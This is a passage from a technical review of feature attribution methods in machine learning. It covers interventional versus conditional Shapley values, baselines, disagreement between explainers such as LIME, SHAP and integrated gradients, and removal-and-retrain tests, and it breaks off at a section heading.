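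A model's inputs are the causes of its output, whatever the causal relations in the world. On this view, keeping the features in $S$ means setting those inputs while the others vary as they normally do, which gives the interventional formula. Janzing and colleagues conclude that it is misguided to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

They also ran simulations with linear functions and took $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ as the true attribution. This formula is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the simulations measure how far the conditional values differ from the interventional ones but can't establish which are right.

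*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that conditional attributions can even move in the wrong direction. In one example, $f = 100x + y$ and the data are three equally likely points, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional attribution of $y$ is about 16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 therefore raises the output by 1 but lowers the attribution of $y$ by about 24, because the attribution mostly reflects what $y$ implies about $x$, and a $y$ of 0 guarantees that $x$ is 1.

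Sundararajan and Najmi favour a fixed baseline. They prove that, for a given baseline, fixed-baseline Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a particular list of properties, all stated in terms of $f$ rather than $v$. One property is that a feature the model ignores gets zero credit. Another is that if the model's output never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature's value can't lower its credit.

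### The case for conditioning

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from what someone who knows only $x_S$ should expect the model to output. The conditional expectation is the guess that minimises the expected squared error. In the example, this guess is 0.8 for someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$. The interventional value of 0 ignores that information.

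Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that models can behave identically on all real data and still get different interventional attributions. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Then the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ return the same output for every input that can occur. At (1, 1), their interventional attributions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). The conditional attributions are (0.5, 0.5) for all three.

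The choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values matters when someone audits a model for discrimination. Frye and colleagues compared two neural networks that predicted from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. The networks agreed on 98.5 percent of the predictions. The interventional Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero for one network and not for the other, while the conditional values were similar for both. An auditor can't tell from conditional values whether a network uses the sex column itself or other columns that correlate with it.

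Frye and colleagues also show that if the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, the conditional $v(S)$ is the true probability of the outcome given $x_S$. The attributions then measure how informative each feature is about the outcome.

Researchers compared conditional and interventional Shapley values by predicting LSD use from ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of questions and divided the accuracy among the questions. The questions' shares agreed with the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten. TreeSHAP's values for that forest were closer to the interventional ones.

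### Estimating the conditional version

The conditional distribution is usually unknown. One way to estimate the model's expected output is to average it over training rows that match $x$ on the known features, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails for continuous data. If no other row shares any feature value with $x$, only $x$ itself matches once one feature is known. The first feature in every ordering therefore gets all the attribution. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features get equal attributions, whatever the model is.

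One demonstration of the problem used records of 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that used three of the ten features. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Counting close rows as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on the definition of "close".

Aas and colleagues propose several alternatives. If the features are jointly normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the missing ones have the conditional mean

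$$\mu_{\bar S \mid S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S).$$

In the example this is $0 + 0.8 \times 1 \times (1 - 0) = 0.8$. For other data, they weight each training row by how close it is to $x$ on the known features. This worked well with up to about three known features, but methods based on the normal distribution did better with more.

In simulations with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all of their methods beat KernelSHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. These simulations used the true conditional Shapley values as the standard, so they have the same limitation as those of Janzing and colleagues, but in the opposite direction.

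Frye and colleagues train a neural network either to generate likely values for the missing features or to predict $v(S)$ directly from partly hidden inputs. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks already trained on many tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. All of these methods rely on a second model in addition to the one being explained, and the second model's errors end up in the attributions.

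### Whether the choice depends on the purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right value function depends on the purpose. Interventional values are the right choice for understanding how a particular model works, while conditional values may be better for learning about the world from the model.

In one experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then reset the features to their means one at a time in each order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed. The log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so a feature's interventional value is exactly how far the log-odds fall when that feature is reset to its mean. The experiment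 is still a useful reminder that an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the model ignores.

For the second purpose, an experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. Forty of 1,000 genes were picked at random, a drug response was simulated as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, and a lasso was trained to predict the response. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, including some that affect the response. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley value recovered more of the 40, because genes the lasso had dropped could still receive credit.

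A simpler remedy that worked about as well was to replace the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, and use interventional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. If the aim is to learn about the data, changing the model may therefore be easier than changing the explanation method.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index. When they included the index in the explanation, conditional attribution gave it credit and gave less to the features the model did use. They say this might help detect a model's indirect reliance on a sensitive feature, but note that a plain correlation analysis can do that too.

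Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. Their main objection to conditional values is that the result depends on which columns you choose to explain. For example, in the model $x_A x_B$ with independent standard normal features, each feature gets a credit of one half at the input (1, 1). If you add a column $C$ that is an exact copy of $B$, the credit for $A$ rises to two thirds, and $B$ and $C$ get one sixth each. The model's predictions haven't changed, but the combined credit for $B$ and its copy has fallen from one half to one third.

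Causal knowledge can settle some of these cases. Frye and others proposed averaging only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. For $f(x) = x_1$, the conditional attribution then becomes (1, 0) if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and (0.2, 0.8) if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. The resulting attributions no longer satisfy the symmetry property, and Kumar and colleagues object that they are very sensitive to how much the user knows about the causes.

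Papers also differ on what "interventional" means. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), it means intervening in the world, so that missing features respond to the known ones according to the causal structure of the data. Under that definition, $x_2$ gets 0.4 if it causes $x_1$ and 0 if $x_1$ causes it. Janzing and colleagues use the word for something closer to what that paper calls a random baseline.

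### Unrealistic filled-in inputs

Kumar and colleagues object to interventional values because they require running the model on inputs that could never occur. In their example, a table contains $x_1$, $x_2$ and a third column equal to $x_1 x_2$. For the row (2, 3, 6), the interventional method keeps 2 and 3 and draws the third value from other rows, so the model may be run on (2, 3, −1), which is unlike anything in its training data.

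Ordinary correlation causes a milder version of the same effect. With the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, real inputs with $x_2 = 1$ have an $x_1$ below −1 only about 0.1 percent of the time. The interventional method draws such a value about 16 percent of the time when it fills in $x_1$. This is harmless for $f(x) = x_1$, because the model follows the same straight line everywhere, but explanations can be misleading if a model behaves differently on unrealistic inputs than on real ones.

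Frye and colleagues tested interventional and conditional values on simulated data for which the correct explanation was known. In each row, the 20 features were all near 0 or all near 1, except in one percent of rows, where the first five features were near the opposite value from the rest. They trained an isolation forest, an anomaly detector made of random trees, which identified every outlier. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest attributions to the first five features. With interventional values, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the noise was lowest, and two thirds failed when it was highest. Explanations with conditional values failed far less often.

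The filler caused this. If the row being explained is mostly near 0 and the filler row is near 1, combining them produces a mixture of zeros and ones, which the detector also flags as an outlier. Other features are then assigned scores for anomalies that the explanation method created.

### Baselines for images and text

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. With a black baseline, this difference is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no credit however much the network relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this on a photograph of a killer whale, where the method does not highlight the black parts of the animal. Shapley values with a black baseline also give black pixels no credit, since replacing a black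 pixel with black changes nothing.

A medical example is more worrying. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but if the baseline is also 0, an attribution method attributes none of the patient's predicted high risk to blood sugar.

Any constant colour has this problem, and the alternatives have others:

- The image furthest from the original, pixel by pixel, avoids the blind spot but contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence.
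- A blurred copy looks like missing information to a person, but it gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours.
- Random noise can happen to match some pixels, which then get almost no credit. Averaging over many noise images fixes this, but treats neighbouring pixels as unrelated.
- Real training images avoid an artificial filler, but the calculation needs more samples to converge.

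The last option, called expected gradients, draws a new baseline $x'$ from the training data $D$ and a new point $\alpha$ on the line for each gradient:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right].$$

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on 1,000 images by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most others. Blurring did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline can score better partly because it uses the same filler as the test. The researchers don't name a best baseline.

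Integrated gradients also uses unrealistic inputs, because the training data doesn't contain half-faded photographs. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this problem milder than the one with Shapley values. With a black baseline, integrated gradients runs the network on darker versions of the whole photograph, while Shapley values require running it on mixtures of original and black pixels.

Text has no natural equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested replacing each token's vector with zeros, but a vector of zeros may not correspond to any actual word. Deleting a word, as LIME does, can leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "the film was not good" turns it into praise. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as another possible reference. If the paraphrase keeps the meaning, the difference in output comes from the wording,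 so the attributions can't show why the model responded to the content.

### Choosing a reference

Sundararajan and Najmi treat the need to choose a baseline as partly an advantage, because the user can choose one that fits their question. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't become younger but may be able to get a diploma. If the baseline has the applicant's own age and differs only in features the applicant can change, age gets an attribution of zero and the total is divided among the features that differ. The drawback is that the user has to choose the baseline and remember it when reading the result.

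Researchers still disagree about whether interventional or conditional values should be the default, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses only conditional values, on the grounds that fixed baselines and interventional values put too much emphasis on the model's algebraic form and too little on the statistics of the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls conditional values standard, but that seems inconsistent with the wide use of KernelSHAP. The choices that Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report therefore include the value function and the reference. Without them, a reader who sees an attribution of 0.4 for $x_2$ can't tell whether the model uses $x_2$ or whether $x_2$ is only correlated with a feature the model uses.

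## How often attribution methods disagree, and why

Attribution methods can give different numbers for the same output even when the software computes each one exactly. For example, four methods each give a different attribution for the function $f(x) = x_1 x_2^2$, whose output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Calculation | Attribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
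| Gradient × input | The derivatives are $x_2^2 = 1$ and $2x_1x_2 = 2$, and both features equal 1 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Occlusion | Setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ the derivatives are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, which integrate to 1/3 and 2/3 | (1/3, 2/3) | 1 |
| Shapley values | Whichever feature joins second adds 1, and each joins second in half of the orderings | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |

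All of these attributions are computed correctly. Gradient × input measures the effect of small changes near (1, 1), where raising $x_2$ by one percent raises the output by about two percent, twice as much as the same change in $x_1$. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature, and removing either one reduces the output to 0. Integrated gradients divides the growth in the output as both features increase together from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ accounts for two thirds of that growth. Shapley values depend only on the outputs at the four combinations of 0 and 1, where $x_1x_2^2$ equals $x_1x_2$, so the exponent makes no difference. With an exponent of 9, integrated gradients would give (0.1, 0.9), while occlusion and Shapley values would stay the same. LIME gives (1/2, 1/2) with a very wide kernel and approaches (1, 1) as the kernel narrows.

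The methods can also rank the features differently. Suppose we add a term $0.4x_3$ to the model, with $x_3 = 1$. All four methods give $x_3$ an attribution of 0.4. This feature ranks last under gradient × input, occlusion and Shapley values, but under integrated gradients it ranks above $x_1$, which gets 1/3.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

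Most of the 25 people cared about which features ranked highest (21 people), the signs of the attributions (19) and the order of the features (18), and 16 also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. But 24 thought the sizes of attributions from different methods were not directly comparable. The units can indeed differ. In the experiments in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), for instance, SHAP values are in units of probability, while LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the feature.

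Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures. Four of them compare the $k$ features with the largest attributions, regardless of sign:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that appears in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appears in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appears in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

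The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any chosen set of features. Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Two explanations can look close or far apart depending on the measure used to compare them. For $x_1x_2^2 + 0.4x_3$, gradient × input ranks the features $x_2, x_1, x_3$ and integrated gradients ranks them $x_2, x_3, x_1$. For the top two features ($k = 2$), feature agreement and rank agreement are both 0.5. Over all three features, feature agreement is 1 by definition, rank agreement is 1/3, pairwise rank agreement is 2/3 and rank correlation is 0.5.

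### The measurements of Krishna and colleagues

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets. Two were tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each table they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees, and they explained the two tree-based models with LIME and KernelSHAP only. The other two datasets were news articles, for which they used an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time), and photographs, for which they used the convolutional network ResNet-18. They chose sample sizes large enough that more samples barely changed the attributions, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

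On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed closely with each other, as did gradient × input and integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed much more with those in the other. The methods disagreed about as much on the neural network as on the logistic regression, or more.

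On the news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.27 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP 0.11. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole segments of the image. The segments were annotated regions, probably only a few per photograph, which makes agreement easier. For individual pixels, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

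These scores need to be compared with chance. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues looked at the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists average 0.71. Krishna and colleagues count disagreement as non-trivial when feature agreement is below 0.75, which is barely above the random average. Rank agreement, in contrast, can be very low for similar lists. If one method ranks the other's fifth feature first and keeps the rest in order, rank agreement is 0 because every position differs, although both lists contain the same five features. Krishna and colleagues found higher agreement with a version that gives partial credit for nearby positions.

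This doesn't change the conclusion that these methods often disagree, because the negative rank correlations don't depend on $k$. But the results predate 2025, and none of the models was a transformer.

### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, five pairs of explanations each for the COMPAS network. Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 percent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers picked the examples. According to the main text, they picked examples with high disagreement, but according to the appendix, they picked those with the highest rank correlation.

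When two methods disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time it was an option. They chose gradient × input only 7 percent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. In a further 23 percent, participants said that LIME and SHAP are better suited to tabular data.

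Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them by personal rules of thumb, such as "picking their favorite algorithm", five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring fidelity to the model. The paper's figure of 86 percent for people who use ad hoc heuristics or are unsure is based on 12 of these 14 people, so it is a rough estimate at best. Choosing by intuition is still worrying, because it favours plausible explanations and so would favour one that hides the model's mistake.

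### Transformers and later measurements

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attribution methods on DistilBERT, a small transformer, and on an LSTM. It used 500 examples from each of five datasets of film reviews and sentence pairs. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.1 means that 55 percent of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance.

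| Methods compared on DistilBERT | Lowest tau | Highest tau |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Agreement was substantially higher on the LSTM. The bottom two rows compare closely related methods. Grad-SHAP works like expected gradients, so with a single baseline it estimates the same integral as integrated gradients. A tau of about 0.5 between these two methods probably reflects sampling noise as well as real differences. Tau also gives a swap between two unimportant tokens as much weight as a swap at the top of the list. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) reports higher agreement between saliency methods with a more suitable correlation measure.

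More recent work confirms that a method should be compared with itself before it is compared with others. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* runs each explainer with different random seeds and treats the resulting variation as a noise floor. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same transformer for tabular data. The feature with the largest average attribution ranked first in 96 to 97 percent of runs on two datasets, but in only 70 percent on a third. Choosing the background rows more carefully raised that to 80 percent. When one method's top feature changes this often between runs, a different top feature from another method is weak evidence of a real difference between the methods.

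SHAP and LIME rank features differently on tabular data. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, the methods' global top-ten lists share eight features. SHAP and LIME order 20 of the 28 pairs of these features the same way, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.43. With only eight features, this agreement is not statistically distinguishable from chance. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranks eleventh under SHAP.

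The newest results on language models are mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a language model on a sentiment task. Integrated gradients and another gradient-based method correlated strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. The weights of a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal features, correlated with none of the three. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, tracing a language model's output to its training examples. Twelve methods agreed well within families, such as those based on gradients or on shared words, but methods from different families could not replace each other.

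A language model can also generate its own explanation of which parts of its input mattered, without any attribution method. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested such explanations on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. It compared the features listed as important with the changes listed as ones that would reverse the model's answer. The two matched poorly for ChatGPT-5 and especially for Llama-3.1, and better for Claude-4.6. These results measure whether a model's explanations are consistent with each other, so they can't be compared with the figures for SHAP or LIME.

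### Linear approximations over different neighbourhoods

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement without trying to explain it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer an explanation that covers eight methods. Each method, they show, fits a simple model $g$ to the complex model $f$ around the input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big].$$

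Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and $\ell$ is the error of $g$ on the changed input. In all eight methods, $g$ is linear and its weights are the attribution. The methods differ in the changes they use, called the neighbourhood, and in whether $g$ has to match the outputs or the slopes of $f$.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Copies of the input with Gaussian noise | Slopes |
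| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Copies of the input with Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | The line from a zero baseline to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The end of that line, next to the input | Slopes |
| LIME | Random masks, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |
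| Occlusion | Masks that involve one feature at a time | Outputs |

When $g$ has to match a set of gradients, the constant vector that minimizes squared error is their average. Averaging over Gaussian noise gives SmoothGrad. Integrated gradients uses the slope with respect to the scaling of the input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do not fit the scheme.

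On this account, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood can fit badly in another. For example, for $x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1), the gradient gives the linear model $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$, and the Shapley values give $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$.

| Input | True output | Gradient's linear model | Shapley linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1.331 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 |

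The gradient is more accurate for a small change, and the Shapley values are more accurate when features are missing. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this tradeoff, which they call a no free lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any linear model can achieve when approximating the model $f$. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. If $f$ is linear, $d = 0$ and one explanation can fit everywhere.

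They also explained 100 predictions each from models of life expectancy and credit risk. The attributions fell into two clusters, with SmoothGrad and plain gradients in one and LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input in the other. The larger cluster did best when they tested the explanations by setting features to zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added Gaussian noise instead. The choice of test therefore largely determines which methods score best.

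This explains the pattern on COMPAS well, including the close agreement between gradients and SmoothGrad. But the theory describes what each method converges to, so it can't explain variation between runs, such as two runs of KernelSHAP having different top features. Part of the gap between the clusters is also a difference of scale, since gradients return a linear model's weights $w_i$ and the larger cluster returns $w_i x_i$. For $5x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 10), gradients rank $x_1$ first and gradient × input ranks $x_2$ first, although both describe the model perfectly.

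### Averaging the explainers

Averaging the methods does not resolve their disagreement. For $x_1x_2^2$, the average of the four attributions in the opening table is about (0.71, 1.04). These values add up to 1.75, although the output changed by 1, and they are not rates of change, effects of removing a feature, or shares of the output. Rescaling each attribution to add up to 1 before averaging gives (0.42, 0.58), which corrects the total, but the result still depends on which methods are included. Adding SmoothGrad, for example, would shift credit towards $x_2$ because SmoothGrad largely repeats the gradient.

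Averaging attributions helps when they differ only by random error around the same target, as with repeated KernelSHAP runs on the same prediction. When methods have different targets, there is no shared value for the average to approach. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* started from the hypothesis that SHAP and LIME agree on the top features and are therefore more robust in combination. The data supported agreement on which features were in the top ten, but not on their order. Features that several methods rank highly may still be a useful shortlist for further tests.

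### Training models so that explainers agree

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explainers to the training objective, so developers can control how much disagreement they accept. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* found that regularising a model significantly increased agreement between saliency methods.

Both approaches change the model, so they can't show which explanation of the original model was right. They may still produce a model that is easier to explain. If a model is linear between the baseline and the input, then gradient × input (measured from the same baseline), occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Changing a model to increase agreement therefore probably makes it more linear, which reduces accuracy if the problem isn't linear. A model could also learn to make the explainers used in training agree while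 others continue to disagree.

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* sorted examples by how confident the model was during training and how much its predictions varied. Attribution methods agreed more on ambiguous examples, where the predictions varied, than on examples the model learned quickly or consistently got wrong, so agreement is not a simple sign that the model finds an example easy.

### Choosing the method from the question

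Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because this amounts to asking which properties the user prefers. They would treat the choice as a modelling decision, which in practice means deciding what the numbers are for before running anything. An engineer who wants to know how a slight change in a sensor reading would affect a prediction needs a gradient. If the concern is that the sensor might fail, occlusion with a realistic replacement value is more suitable. Dividing a loan score's difference from a baseline among the applicant's features requires a method that satisfies completeness, which rules out gradients and occlusion for most models.

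Han and colleagues propose a more specific rule, that the method should recover the complex model exactly if that model is linear. For continuous features, this favours plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which return the weights, over methods that return weights times feature values. Integrated gradients and gradient × input also pass if a small change to the loss removes the multiplication by the input. For yes-or-no features, the rule favours LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion.

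The rule is not entirely neutral, because $w_i x_i$ is the right answer for a linear model with a zero baseline if the goal is to divide credit. Passing the test on linear models also guarantees little about other models. The plain gradient passes, for example, but has problems when a model saturates.

Choosing a method by the question it answers can still leave more than one option. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the change in output from a baseline among the features, but they give different attributions for $x_1x_2^2$. Integrated gradients is the better choice if the user cares about the outputs between the baseline and the input. If a feature can only be present or absent, intermediate values have no meaning, so Shapley values are the better choice.

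### What agreement is evidence for

If gradient × input, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on a prediction when they use the same baseline, this is some evidence that the model is close to linear between the baseline and the input, since the three methods must agree when the model is linear there. The choice among them also hardly matters for that prediction. Agreement between gradients and SmoothGrad is weaker evidence, because those two methods are likely to agree anyway.

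Attribution methods can agree and still misrepresent the model. In the earlier saturation example, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), gradient × input and occlusion wrongly agree that neither feature matters. Neely and colleagues object to judging a new method by its correlation with established ones, because no established method is known to be right. They suggest checking whether explanations match human intuition for the case at hand, but that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Tests against the model's behaviour are better, though *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that these tests also conflict. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that a local explanation gives no definite information about the model unless one also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable.

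Agreement between methods on one model is also little guide to the explanations for another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP throughout to compare models that make the same predictions, and shows that their attributions can still differ. A bank that retrains its loan model may therefore see the explanations change even though every applicant gets the same decision. The change can reflect a real difference in which features the two models use.

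## Testing whether attributions reflect what the model uses

Two attribution methods can agree and both be wrong, so researchers also test attributions against the model's behaviour. Since nobody knows exactly which features a deep network uses, they remove features, randomize the network's weights, build datasets in which the predictive features are known, or change the network's internals directly.

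### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes an input's features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the model's output after each step. A faster fall in the output gives the attribution a better score. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order, so a faster rise gives a better score. The usual summary is the area under each test's output curve.

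Different rankings can score best on these two tests, even for a very small model. One example is $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The table shows the sum of the outputs along each curve.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Sum (low is good) | Outputs during insertion | Sum (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.3, 1.3, 0.3, 0 | 2.9 | 0, 1, 1, 1.3 | 3.3 |
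| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1.3, 1.3, 1, 0 | 3.6 | 0, 1, 1.3, 1.3 | 3.6 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1.3, 1, 1, 0 | 3.3 | 0, 0.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 2.9 |

The first ranking is the best for deletion, while the second is the best for insertion but the worst for deletion. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ can replace each other, the output falls by 1 only once both are gone, so it is better to delete them together. During insertion, whichever of the two is added second does not change the output, so it should come last. The Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), give the first ranking.

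A larger problem is that the model has to process inputs unlike anything in its training data. To measure this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. When they trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53 percent.

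The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them. The original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images. A steep deletion curve can have the same cause, in which case it is not evidence that the removed pixels were important.

### Retraining after removal

To separate the two effects, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They computed an attribution for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average colour. They trained five networks from scratch on the modified images. The further these networks' test accuracy falls, the better the attribution method scores. As controls, they removed pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector, since neither choice depends on the network.

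On three photograph datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation never did better than random removal and usually did worse. Adding SmoothGrad to gradients or integrated gradients made them even worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

The poor results may partly reflect how the test treats negative attributions. Removal tests usually rank features by the size of the attribution and ignore the sign, according to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024). Hooker and colleagues apparently kept the signs for the basic methods, which would rank the most strongly negative pixels last. When they squared the attributions first, all three methods did slightly better than random, which is still weak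 for methods that people use to explain individual decisions.

A more basic objection to ROAR is that it tests attributions on retrained networks, not on the network they explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies a dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information. Measuring accuracy at several levels of removal helps detect such redundancy, because accuracy drops sharply once all the pixels containing that information are removed.

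Their demonstration on artificial data shows how far the information in a dataset can differ from what the model uses. They generated 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and created the worst possible attribution by ranking the other 12 first. Removing those 12 without retraining the model quickly lowered accuracy, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until they began removing the four informative features.

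Hooker and colleagues count this in favour of retraining, but the deletion test may have accurately reflected what the model uses. In their formula, all 16 features share a noise term, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four. In a simpler version, $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone, so the best model is $x_1 - x_2$. An attribution of zero for $x_2$ would correctly show that $x_2$ contains no signal, but it would wrongly imply that the model doesn't use it.

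### Information in the shape of the mask

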